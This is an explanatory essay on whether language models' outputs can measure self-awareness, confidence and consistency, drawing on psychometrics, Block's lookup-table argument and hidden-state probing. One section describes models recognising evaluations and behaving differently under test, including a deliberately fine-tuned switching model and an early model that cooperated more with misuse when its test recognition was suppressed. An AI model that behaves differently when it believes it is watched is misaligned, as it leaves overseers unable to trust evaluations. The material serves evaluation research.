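# Measuring Self-Awareness and Internal Consistency in Language Models from Their Outputs

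## What is being measured and what an observer can see

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers often describe the models in psychological terms, saying that a model knows the limits of its knowledge, holds stable values, or is torn between two instructions. The evidence is usually text that the model produced. Whether text can support such claims is a question about measurement. Psychologists faced a version of this question long before, since nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly either.

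Suppose a user asks a model for the year of a minor treaty, and the model gives a year and adds, "I am not sure about this." The added sentence may reflect an internal estimate of whether the answer is right. It could also be a phrase that training rewarded whenever a question mentioned something obscure, in which case it reflects the question and tells the reader nothing about this particular answer. A single response can't show which explanation is correct. To use the sentence as a measurement, an observer has to state what it should vary with and then check. For example, the observer can test whether the model adds it more often to wrong years than to right ones among treaties that look equally obscure, and whether the rate stays the same when only the politeness of the question changes.

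Different processes could produce a sentence that passes these checks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts of stated confidence. The model may simply be reading out the probabilities that produced the answer, or it may be reporting a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Telling these apart requires knowing what happens inside the model between the prompt and the text.

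### From prompt to text

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these lists, one layer after another, and at each layer the list for a token can take in information from the tokens before it. The list at a given layer and token position is a hidden state. In a large model it runs to thousands of numbers, and it does not appear in the text. From the last hidden state the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into token probabilities:

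pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. The same procedure produces both the year and the words "I am not sure about this" that follow it.

An invented example shows how much the last step affects the output. After the prompt "The capital of Australia is", suppose the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. The user sees only one of the three names. At T = 0.5, the same scores give probabilities of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so Canberra appears more often, although the hidden states computed from the prompt are unchanged.

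Commercial products often have additional ordinary code around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for this code, which constructs prompts, processes answers and calls external tools. A user may therefore be reading a reply to a longer prompt than the one they typed.

### Four levels of access

How much of this process an observer can see varies a good deal.

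| What the observer has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| One answer | Reading the text and checking it against the facts |
| Many sampled answers | Estimating how often the model gives each answer, and comparing answers across wordings |
| Token probabilities | Scoring any answer after any text, including an answer the model did not give |
| Hidden states | Training a probe (a small classifier that reads a property off the hidden states), or altering the states and watching how the text changes |

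Text counts as output, whether the observer has one answer or a thousand, and hidden states count as internals, but token probabilities have been classified as both. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reads them from what it calls the model's output distribution. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), lists final-layer probabilities among internal computational signals. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses both descriptions.

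Token probabilities determine how often a model produces each text, so an observer can estimate them by sampling many answers. After 100 samples, the estimate for an answer with a true probability of one half has a standard error of five percentage points. Reading the probabilities directly gives the same information with less sampling. But it also lets the observer insert an answer where the model would almost never have produced it and see its probability there, which no practical amount of sampling would reveal.

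Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average score based on token probabilities was .149 when the answer followed a bare question and .732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. They also tested whether this score or the confidence the models stated in words was better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual rate of correct answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better-calibrated measure changed with the context. A token probability depends on the context as well as the answer, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed measure of the model's confidence in that answer.

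The cautious convention is to use "outputs alone" only for text and to state when a result also needs token probabilities. The distinction also matters in practice because outsiders cannot always get these probabilities from commercial providers.

### What "self-awareness" runs together

Limited access is one of two problems. The other is that the terms for what researchers want to measure have several meanings, and "self-awareness" is probably the most ambiguous.

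A model can learn facts about itself in training, just as it learns facts about France. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), some tasks in *The Situational Awareness Dataset*, a set of tests by Laine and colleagues, ask models to report facts about their training data and deployment. Answering correctly does not require introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard design for these programs) because it was trained to do so.

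Monitoring one's own confidence is a different ability. In the treaty example, it determines whether the model signals doubt where its answers are wrong. Researchers usually classify this ability as metacognition, which means monitoring one's own cognitive states and using the result to guide behaviour, though Liu and colleagues found no consensus on the term. Some of the papers they surveyed use it for little more than revising a draft. The most important measure here is metacognitive sensitivity, or how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

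Introspection is a narrower concept still. It means learning about one's own current state from that state rather than from outside evidence, but authors disagree about what else it requires. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires that the model has already registered the fact about its state internally before reporting it. This amounts to a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires experiments to show privileged access, meaning that the model uses information about itself that nobody could recover from the input or from its past behaviour.

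Last, people sometimes use "awareness" to mean experience, or whether there is anything it is like to be the system. In *AwarenessBench*, a collection of 14,381 test items, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring awareness as a practical proxy for consciousness, partly because many theorists regard awareness as a prerequisite for it. If those theorists are right, a lack of awareness counts against consciousness, but finding awareness would still leave the question open.

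Success on one of these constructs is weak evidence of success on the others. A model could recite its own release date but hedge at random. Another could hedge in the right places by recognising types of question that language models tend to get wrong, without any access to its current state.

### Consistency and conflict

"Consistent" also has several meanings. In the weakest sense, a model is consistent if it gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. A stronger requirement is that its answers to different questions fit together logically. If a model answers that Ben Nevis is higher than Snowdon and that Snowdon is higher than Scafell Pike, those answers imply that Ben Nevis is higher than Scafell Pike, even if nobody asks it to compare those two. Coherence of preferences applies to choices, so a model that picks A over B and B over C should not pick C over A.

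None of these implies the others. A model can answer each of three questions the same way every time, even though the three answers are incompatible. Answers can also agree and still be false. For preferences, there is often no fact to check an answer against, so evaluators have to rely more on coherence.

The word "conflict" can refer to four different things. A model may write about being pulled in two directions. Its text may contain an opposition, as when an answer opens by refusing a request and ends by fulfilling it. Its answers may split across samples, half of them yes and half no. Finally, the model may have internal conflict in the strict sense, where internal states that favour incompatible outputs are active at the same time. The first three do not establish the fourth, because each can have a more ordinary explanation. Human writing is full of people describing their inner struggles,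 and a model trained on it can produce the description without the struggle. An even split of answers might come from two strong and opposed tendencies or from having no basis for either answer.

### Operationalisation and construct validity

Self-awareness, coherence and conflict in these senses are constructs, meaning properties that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements. Researchers operationalise a construct by choosing a task and a scoring rule to stand in for it. The behaviour they record in the model's outputs on that task is called the behavioural proxy.

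One of the four components of Li and colleagues' self-awareness score is "self-image", the stability of a model's picture of itself. To measure it, they ask a question such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" ten times, sort the replies into categories, and add up the squares of each category's share of the replies. Ten identical replies score 1, and an even split between two flavours scores 0.5. Apart from a small correction for the number of replies, the score is the chance that two replies picked at random fall in the same category.

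With the invented Australian probabilities, that chance is .54 at a temperature of 1 and .83 at a temperature of 0.5. Lowering the temperature would thus raise the measured stability without changing the hidden states behind the first word of the reply. A program that always printed "vanilla" would score a perfect 1. The score measures the sameness of replies under given settings, but inferring a self-image from it is doubtful.

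Psychologists call the strength of that step construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to measure. The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which covers cases where no single measure is good enough to define the quality of interest. They imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might equally measure academic ambition. In further imagined findings, the scores correlate .45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The whole pattern, including the lack of correlation with class and vocational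 aims, supports the anxiety interpretation and makes the ambition interpretation less plausible.

Both checks on "I am not sure about this" test predictions of the monitoring account. If that account is right, the model should hedge more when its answer is wrong, and its hedging should not vary with factors such as politeness.

Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a measure can become better than the crude standard first used to check it. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, then found that it was more regular than touch, and finally developed a physical theory that explained why mercury expands. Experiments on hidden states might one day do something similar for self-reports. For now, these experiments are fallible measurements too, and a probe's reading of "uncertainty" needs validating as much as a model's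 statement that it is uncertain.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes using formal measurement models from psychology, on the reasoning that many imperfect tests together can estimate an ability better than one. This should help with errors that differ from test to test, but it would help much less if every test of self-awareness gave higher scores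 to fluent first-person talk.

Which of two models scores better can depend on the measure used. Cacioli illustrates this with two constructed models. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and it states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Expected calibration error, a common score, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Model A gets a perfect 0, and Model B gets 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. But Model B ranks higher on a score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because its confidence is always lower when it is wrong. Model A's constant 90% can't separate them at all. Both scores can reasonably be said to measure whether a model's stated confidence is appropriate.

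Real models show a similar pattern in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), where they answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one was .769 for DeepSeek-R1 and .565 for Gemma 3 27B, where .5 is chance level. On a separate set of 524 items, models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers and failed a validity screen, while Gemma passed. Across the 20 models that took both tests, the rank correlation between the two measures was .00.

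The comparison is imperfect because the questions differed as well as the response format. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 made only six errors, too few to show whether its withdrawals were related to being wrong. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), the source of the keep-or-withdraw items, acknowledges that they may measure response style as much as monitoring. Cronbach and Meehl explained that when two tests of one construct fail to agree as expected, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in either test or in the construct itself. Because of this ambiguity, Cacioli recommends that any statement about a model's confidence name the probe and the task that produced it.

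## Why different internal states can produce the same text

Two systems can produce the same text for different reasons. This problem is more basic than a disagreement between two measures of confidence. Better tests might explain the disagreement, but even perfect tests of behaviour would not remove this problem.

The philosopher Ned Block gave a well-known argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he rejects the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He considers all the conversations that two people could type in an hour, which are enormous in number but finite because English has finitely many words. A team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible and stores them on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with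 A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine prints the fourth sentence of a conversation that begins with A, B and C. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies stay sensible for the whole hour whatever the judge types, because the programmers chose all of them beforehand.

If Block is right, a system could reply sensibly to every possible hour of questions without being intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces its replies. He claims only that some methods, such as looking the replies up, rule intelligence out. He imagines Martians who behave like humans but process information differently, and he counts them as intelligent.

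The same construction works for self-reports. A table could contain "I am not sure about this" after every wrong answer to a treaty question and after none of the correct ones. It would pass both checks from the previous section even though it monitors nothing, because it would hedge more on wrong answers and its hedging would not depend on politeness.

Block's argument is weaker when applied to real systems. He estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words (a figure he calls arbitrary) and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He accepts that a machine that stores them all may be impossible to build, since a counterexample only has to be logically possible to refute a definition. But why an actual model hedged is an empirical question, and a model with a trillion stored numbers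 has no room for that many strings.

The table also contains no general rule. If the programmers had left out a conversation, the machine could not use the other entries to continue it. Block suggests that what the machine lacks may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Sensible answers to new kinds of question are therefore evidence against a stored table and for some mechanism that generalises, but they do not show which one. A model might hedge about a treaty because it has detected that its recall is weak, or because it has learned which topics language models get wrong. Both mechanisms are compact and extend to new questions, and the practical problem in measuring self-awareness from text is telling mechanisms like these apart.

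### Agreement on a finite test

Block's machine gives sensible replies to every possible input. Evaluators more often face two candidate explanations that agree only on the questions they asked. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this situation for alignment, meaning whether a system follows its intended objectives and norms, but the reasoning also applies to other hidden properties.

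Let θ be a hypothesis about a system that fixes how it would respond in every possible interaction. An evaluation E covers only a finite set of interactions. If θ is true, each possible set of results D has some probability P_θ(D). The indistinguishability set of the true hypothesis θ* contains every hypothesis that gives the same probabilities:

I(E, θ*) = {θ : P_θ(D) = P_θ*(D) for every D}

A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis shares its probabilities, so that its indistinguishability set has one member. Santos-Grueiro's theorem rests on three assumptions:

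- The evaluator observes behaviour only in the finite set of interactions that E covers.
- The system's responses can depend on a signal z that carries information about whether a test is under way.
- At least two hypotheses agree on every interaction in the test and disagree somewhere outside it.

No behavioural test using E can therefore distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of a transcript is the product, over all turns, of the probabilities of the evaluator's question and the model's response, averaged over the values of z that occur in the test. Both hypotheses give every response the same probability, so these products are equal, and any score the evaluator computes from the transcripts has the same distribution under both.

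The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, and its conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. It gives no estimate of how common such pairs are among real models. But it does show that collecting more data from the same test won't help, because more data only improves the estimate of P_θ, which is the same under both hypotheses.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. He also presents a fine-tuned language model that behaved like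 a compliant model in a marked test setting and differently outside it.

He does not conclude that behavioural tests are useless or that compliant models are deceptive. A test can still rule out hypotheses. If a model hedges as often on right answers as on wrong ones, that is evidence against the claim that its hedging tracks its errors, even if other explanations remain possible.

### When the model recognises the test

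A test covers only some cases, but an evaluator can normally make them represent the rest by drawing the questions at random from real use. This works less well if the model responds to signs that it is being tested, as the second agent responded to guardrails. For a language model, such signs might include a standard format or an implausible scenario. Testing then changes the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure, and repeating the test does not average out the error.

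Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on the size of this effect:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any set of responses. I is how much information, in nats, the model's input carries about which situation it is in, assuming both are equally likely beforehand. If I is 0.02, V is at most 0.2, so no type of response can be more than 20 percentage points more common in tests than in real use. If I is 0, V is also 0. Making tests more realistic therefore helps even when the evaluator doesn't know how the model would use cues that it is being tested.

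Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which has already made some measurements unreliable. Anthropic, which develops Claude, withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often written that it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

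A remark such as "this looks like a test" is a self-report, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test. They cite UK AI Security Institute results for two successive Claude models. When evaluators asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The question might have led the model to work out the answer, so 45.5% is not necessarily the rate at which Opus 4.6 recognised tests while taking them.

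Anthropic looked for recognition that never appears in the text by training a second model to describe hidden states in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), this model describes a hidden state, another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding.

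Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's tests, applies this method to simulated conversations, excluding those that openly mentioned evaluation. Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no sign of recognition, 9.4% were unclear and 7.6% showed some. The table combines this last group with the turns that showed no sign, but hugobowne's notes on the card, in *Evaluation Awareness*, give the split.

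| | Text mentions a test | Text does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states suggest recognition | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Hidden states do not | 0.8% | 83.0% |

In about 2,700 turns of real use inside the company, the hidden states suggested recognition in seven, and the text never did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check these readings against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Instead they tested predictions, much as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Signs of recognition appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the test inputs to be more realistic. These results support the readings as a rough measure across many conversations, but give less support to any single reading, because the descriptions sometimes include false claims about the text the model had read. In the Mythos Preview tests, a separate probe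 for recognition agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to check individual prompts, using a test model that adds a mark to its answer when it recognises an evaluation. They tested ten probes and two other families of methods for reading hidden states, and none recovered the mark reliably. They did not test Anthropic's method, and the mark is an output used as a proxy for recognition. Still, they consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues, so the failure is a reason for caution about harder cases.

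In some open models, probes appear to distinguish evaluations from deployment better than the models' own answers do. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared the two on 400 items, half from evaluations and half from deployment. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best probe scored .873 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, while only 50.8% of the model's usable answers were correct. Chance is one half on both measures. But only 60% of that model's replies were usable, and the probe had no such advantage for Gemma 2 2B, where it scored .756 and 77.0% of the model's answers were correct. The tasks also differ, since the probe only has to rank the items, while the model has to choose a label. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it.

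Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open reasoning models' written remarks about being tested had little causal effect on their benchmark behaviour, whereas Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take covert actions less often. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns associated with test recognition in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but its tendencies to deceive and seek power changed little. Test recognition probably distorts some measurements much more than others.

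### How much an output says about a state

Complete indistinguishability is an extreme case. More often, an output is somewhat more likely when the state is present than when it is absent. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

LR = P(output | state) / P(output | no state)

The vertical bar means "given". Multiplying the odds that the state was present before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

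Suppose, as an invented example, that a model reports uncertainty in 80% of cases when it has a particular internal state and in 60% of cases when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. If the state had a prior probability of 50%, a report of uncertainty moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:3 and raises the probability to only about 57%. If the prior probability was 10%, the report raises it to about 13%. The absence of a report is slightly more informative, since its ratio is 0.2 / 0.4, which lowers a probability of 50% to 33%.

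The 80% figure on its own would make the report look like good evidence. The 60% figure is usually harder to obtain, because it requires cases where the researcher knows the state is absent. That rate could easily be high in a model that has learned to imitate how people describe themselves.

Repeated reports help only if they are independent once the presence or absence of the state is fixed. In that case, ten reports with a ratio of 4/3 each would multiply to about 18 and raise even odds to 95%. But ten samples from one model share the same training, and if that training attached the phrase to the topic, the later reports add almost nothing to the first. For two hypotheses in the same indistinguishability set, the ratio is exactly 1 for every possible result, so repetition never changes the odds.

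A rough calculation from the Mythos Preview figures treats the hidden-state readings as correct and excludes the unclear turns. The text mentioned a test in about 4.4% of the turns with internal recognition (0.3 out of 6.8) and in about 1% of the turns without it (0.8 out of 83.8). A mention therefore has a likelihood ratio of between 4 and 5, although rounding makes this imprecise. Silence has a ratio of about 0.97, so it is almost no evidence against internal recognition.

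The same figures give reason to doubt the internal readings. Only 27% of the turns in which the text mentioned a test (0.3 out of 1.1) had a matching hidden-state reading, yet a model that writes that it is being tested has presumably registered something like that internally. Anthropic took its readings at the start of each turn, so they could have missed recognition that arose while the model was writing, and they may have missed other cases too. It would therefore be a mistake to score the text as if the readings were the truth.

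### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers deny that there is anything more to find once two systems behave the same in all possible circumstances. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaves in the ways essential to a speaker has as good a claim as a human to implicit knowledge of meaning, however different its mechanism. Gilbert Ryle compared mental properties to brittleness, which he took to be the fact that something breaks easily, not a hidden cause of the breaking. Block reports that defenders of functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, similarly argue that internal differences are irrelevant to whether a system is intelligent if they have no effect on its actual or potential behaviour. On this view, the construct to be measured is the disposition to behave.

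This reply works well for calibration, because no discovery about hidden states could show that a well-calibrated model was badly calibrated, but it works poorly for introspection, because a report counts as introspective only if it comes from the state it describes, which makes the mechanism part of the definition. Functionalists who count relations among internal states as part of a causal role also need more evidence than the text provides. Even when a construct is purely a disposition, nobody observes all the behaviour it covers. Santos-Grueiro defines his hypotheses by behaviour across all possible interactions, so his theorem applies even if Dummett and Ryle are right.

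Others agree with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but dispute his explanation. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, attributes this lack to the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Daniel Dennett proposed adding to the definition a condition that the system must reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on internal processing. An evaluator can make the same concession, because knowing that a model has limited memory is a good reason to rule out a lookup table.

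Background knowledge narrows the candidates in this way in any science. Finite observations always fit several hypotheses, as Santos-Grueiro notes, but scientists still reach well-supported conclusions. Block appeals to common sense and to experiments in cognitive psychology when he considers how he can be sure that people are not lookup machines.

Simplicity may also favor the hypothesis that a model behaves the same way everywhere, since such a model seems simpler than one that switches between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro replies that standard fine-tuning produced his switching model without difficulty, so training does not reliably exclude such models. His example establishes that they are possible, but because he set out to produce one, it provides little evidence of how often switching arises unintentionally. A preference for the simpler hypothesis may therefore still be reasonable.

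Varied tests seem to me the strongest resource.

Tests based on outputs work when the rival hypotheses predict different outputs. In the treaty example, an evaluator could look for obscure treaties whose dates the model reliably gets right. If the model monitors its own recall, it should rarely hedge on these treaties. If it reacts to obscure topics, it should hedge on them as often as on the treaties it gets wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model would hedge 20% of the time if it monitors its recall and 80% of the time if it reacts to obscurity. A single hedge then favours the second explanation by a ratio of 4 to 1, three times the ratio in the earlier example.

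If two hypotheses predict the same text on every test anyone can run, telling them apart requires observing something other than text. Santos-Grueiro points out that also recording the model's hidden states can separate such hypotheses if they imply different internal computations, though he does not claim that current methods of reading those states are good enough to guarantee this.

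## What is lost between the internal state and the answer

Researchers who record a model's hidden states often find information there that its answers do not show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked for the step where this information is lost. They traced one kind of judgement, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, from the hidden states through the token probabilities to the printed word.

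They used 600 short arguments, which combine 30 logical structures with 20 topics. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single edit, which usually turned a positive statement negative or the reverse. This gave 1,200 trials, half of them valid. The prompt listed the premises and asked for one word, YES or NO. Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), answered YES all 1,200 times. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, and its answers alone gave no evidence that it could tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

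A probe on the hidden states at layer 18 could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure so that the test structure was never in the training data. The probe's area under the curve (AUC) was .964. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

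Most of this information also reached the model's final token scores, known as logits. Here the answer depends on the margin between two of them:

m = z_YES − z_NO

If the software always takes the highest-scoring token, as it did in this experiment, the model answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Computing m takes no probe and no training, and ranking the conclusions by m gave an AUC of .887. In most pairs, m was higher for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one, but it was always above zero, so the model answered YES every time.

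### A threshold in the wrong place

The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. In a normal distribution, only about two values in a million fall that far below the average, so 1,200 trials without a NO would be expected. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.3 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.6. The margins rank the two conclusions correctly, but both are positive, so both answers are YES and the ranking is lost.

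Moving the threshold recovers most of the lost accuracy. Villuri and colleagues fitted only the threshold, again on 29 structures at a time, and tested it on the one they had left out. With the threshold at 2.93 instead of 0, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Setting it at the median margin worked just as well, although this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, while the order of the conclusions stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of .79). This method is more useful to an outside observer because it requires access only to the prompt.

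The size of the offset depends heavily on the wording. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −.93), while the margin's AUC changed much less. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however well the margin ranked the conclusions. Arbitrary labels could instead reverse the ranking. When "B" stood for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of .03 in one option order. That ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so it is nearly as informative as one with an AUC of .97, but no threshold can correct it.

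Larger models of the same family had little trouble with the threshold:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUC | .964 | .989 | .989 |
| Margin, AUC | .887 | .979 | .980 |
| Correct when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Correct with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Correct in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free text because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. An evaluator who scored those replies as errors would conclude that the larger model was worse at logic, when it was mostly worse at following the answer format.

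The model's answers are all YES also because the software always takes the top token. If it instead samples at a temperature of 1, the ratio of the probability of YES to that of NO is e^m for a margin of m, so a margin of 2.93 gives about 19 YES answers for every NO. If the fitted threshold is in the units of the raw scores, the repaired rule amounts to classing a conclusion as invalid when the model answers NO more than about 5% of the time. An observer with only the text could apply that rule by sampling repeatedly. With 400 samples of each conclusion, the standard error of a rate near 5% is about 1.1 percentage points.

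Larger margins soon make this impractical. At a margin of 6.9, the probability p of a NO is 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting no NO at all in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 samples. A single NO would only show that the answer is possible. An observer would need roughly 23,500 samples per conclusion to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a NO rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 2 in 1,000 at the 5% significance level.

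### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

A wrong threshold is only one reason answers might carry no information. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases, which an evaluator can identify by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Case | Margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
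| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that they tested |

"Concealed" means that the hidden states separate valid from invalid conclusions along a direction that the final scores do not reflect. It does not imply any intention to hide. "Absent" means only that a linear probe did not find the information, which the model may still store in a more complicated form.

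A model may give the same run of YES answers whether its internal verdict is miscalibrated, concealed or absent, so the answers alone don't favor any of these explanations over the others. Changing the prompt can only partly separate them. If worked examples bring accuracy well above chance, the verdict was probably there but miscalibrated, although examples can also teach a model to do something it wasn't doing before. If they don't help, an observer without internal access can't tell whether the verdict is concealed or absent.

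A second task tested whether the method would give a null result when there was nothing to find. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges whether a statement of the ant's final position is true. The false positions were the true end points of other paths, so the statement alone could not reveal the answer. A probe given only the statement scored .500.

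The 0.6B model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored .538 and the probe .581, so there was little to recover at any stage. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored .587 and the probe .704. The margin kept less than half of the probe's advantage over chance on these shorter paths, compared with more than four fifths in the logic task. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but their maze results suggest that the proportion varies with the task. They did not test any model above 8 billion parameters.

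### Do models know more than they show?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four open models and ten datasets to detect wrong answers. The signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model's answers to trivia questions, a probe at that position had an AUC of .85, compared with .75 for the best score based on output logits. They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. This improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error, with the largest gains where the model's samples did not favor the correct answer.

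These probes did not detect a general signal of truth. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one task and applied it to another, it rarely did better than the output logits alone, unless the two tasks required similar skills.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into a definition. They take a question, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and compute

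K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher K, averaged over many questions, than every score based on its token probabilities. One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly. P(True), the probability that the model says "True" when judging a proposed answer, ranked five correctly, and a probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

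Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K exceeded the best output-based K by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because P(True) worked well on Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The formula above implies that such an answer is probably generated less than 0.3% of the time. An observer could not learn from any feasible amount of sampling that the model favours it internally.

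A misplaced threshold cannot explain this gap, because K, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. More information may be lost on the way to the output when a model recalls a name than when it answers a yes-or-no question. Still, 40% could overstate the loss. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. They also trained the probe on labelled answers, but not the output-based scores. A trained combination of output signals might close some of the gap.

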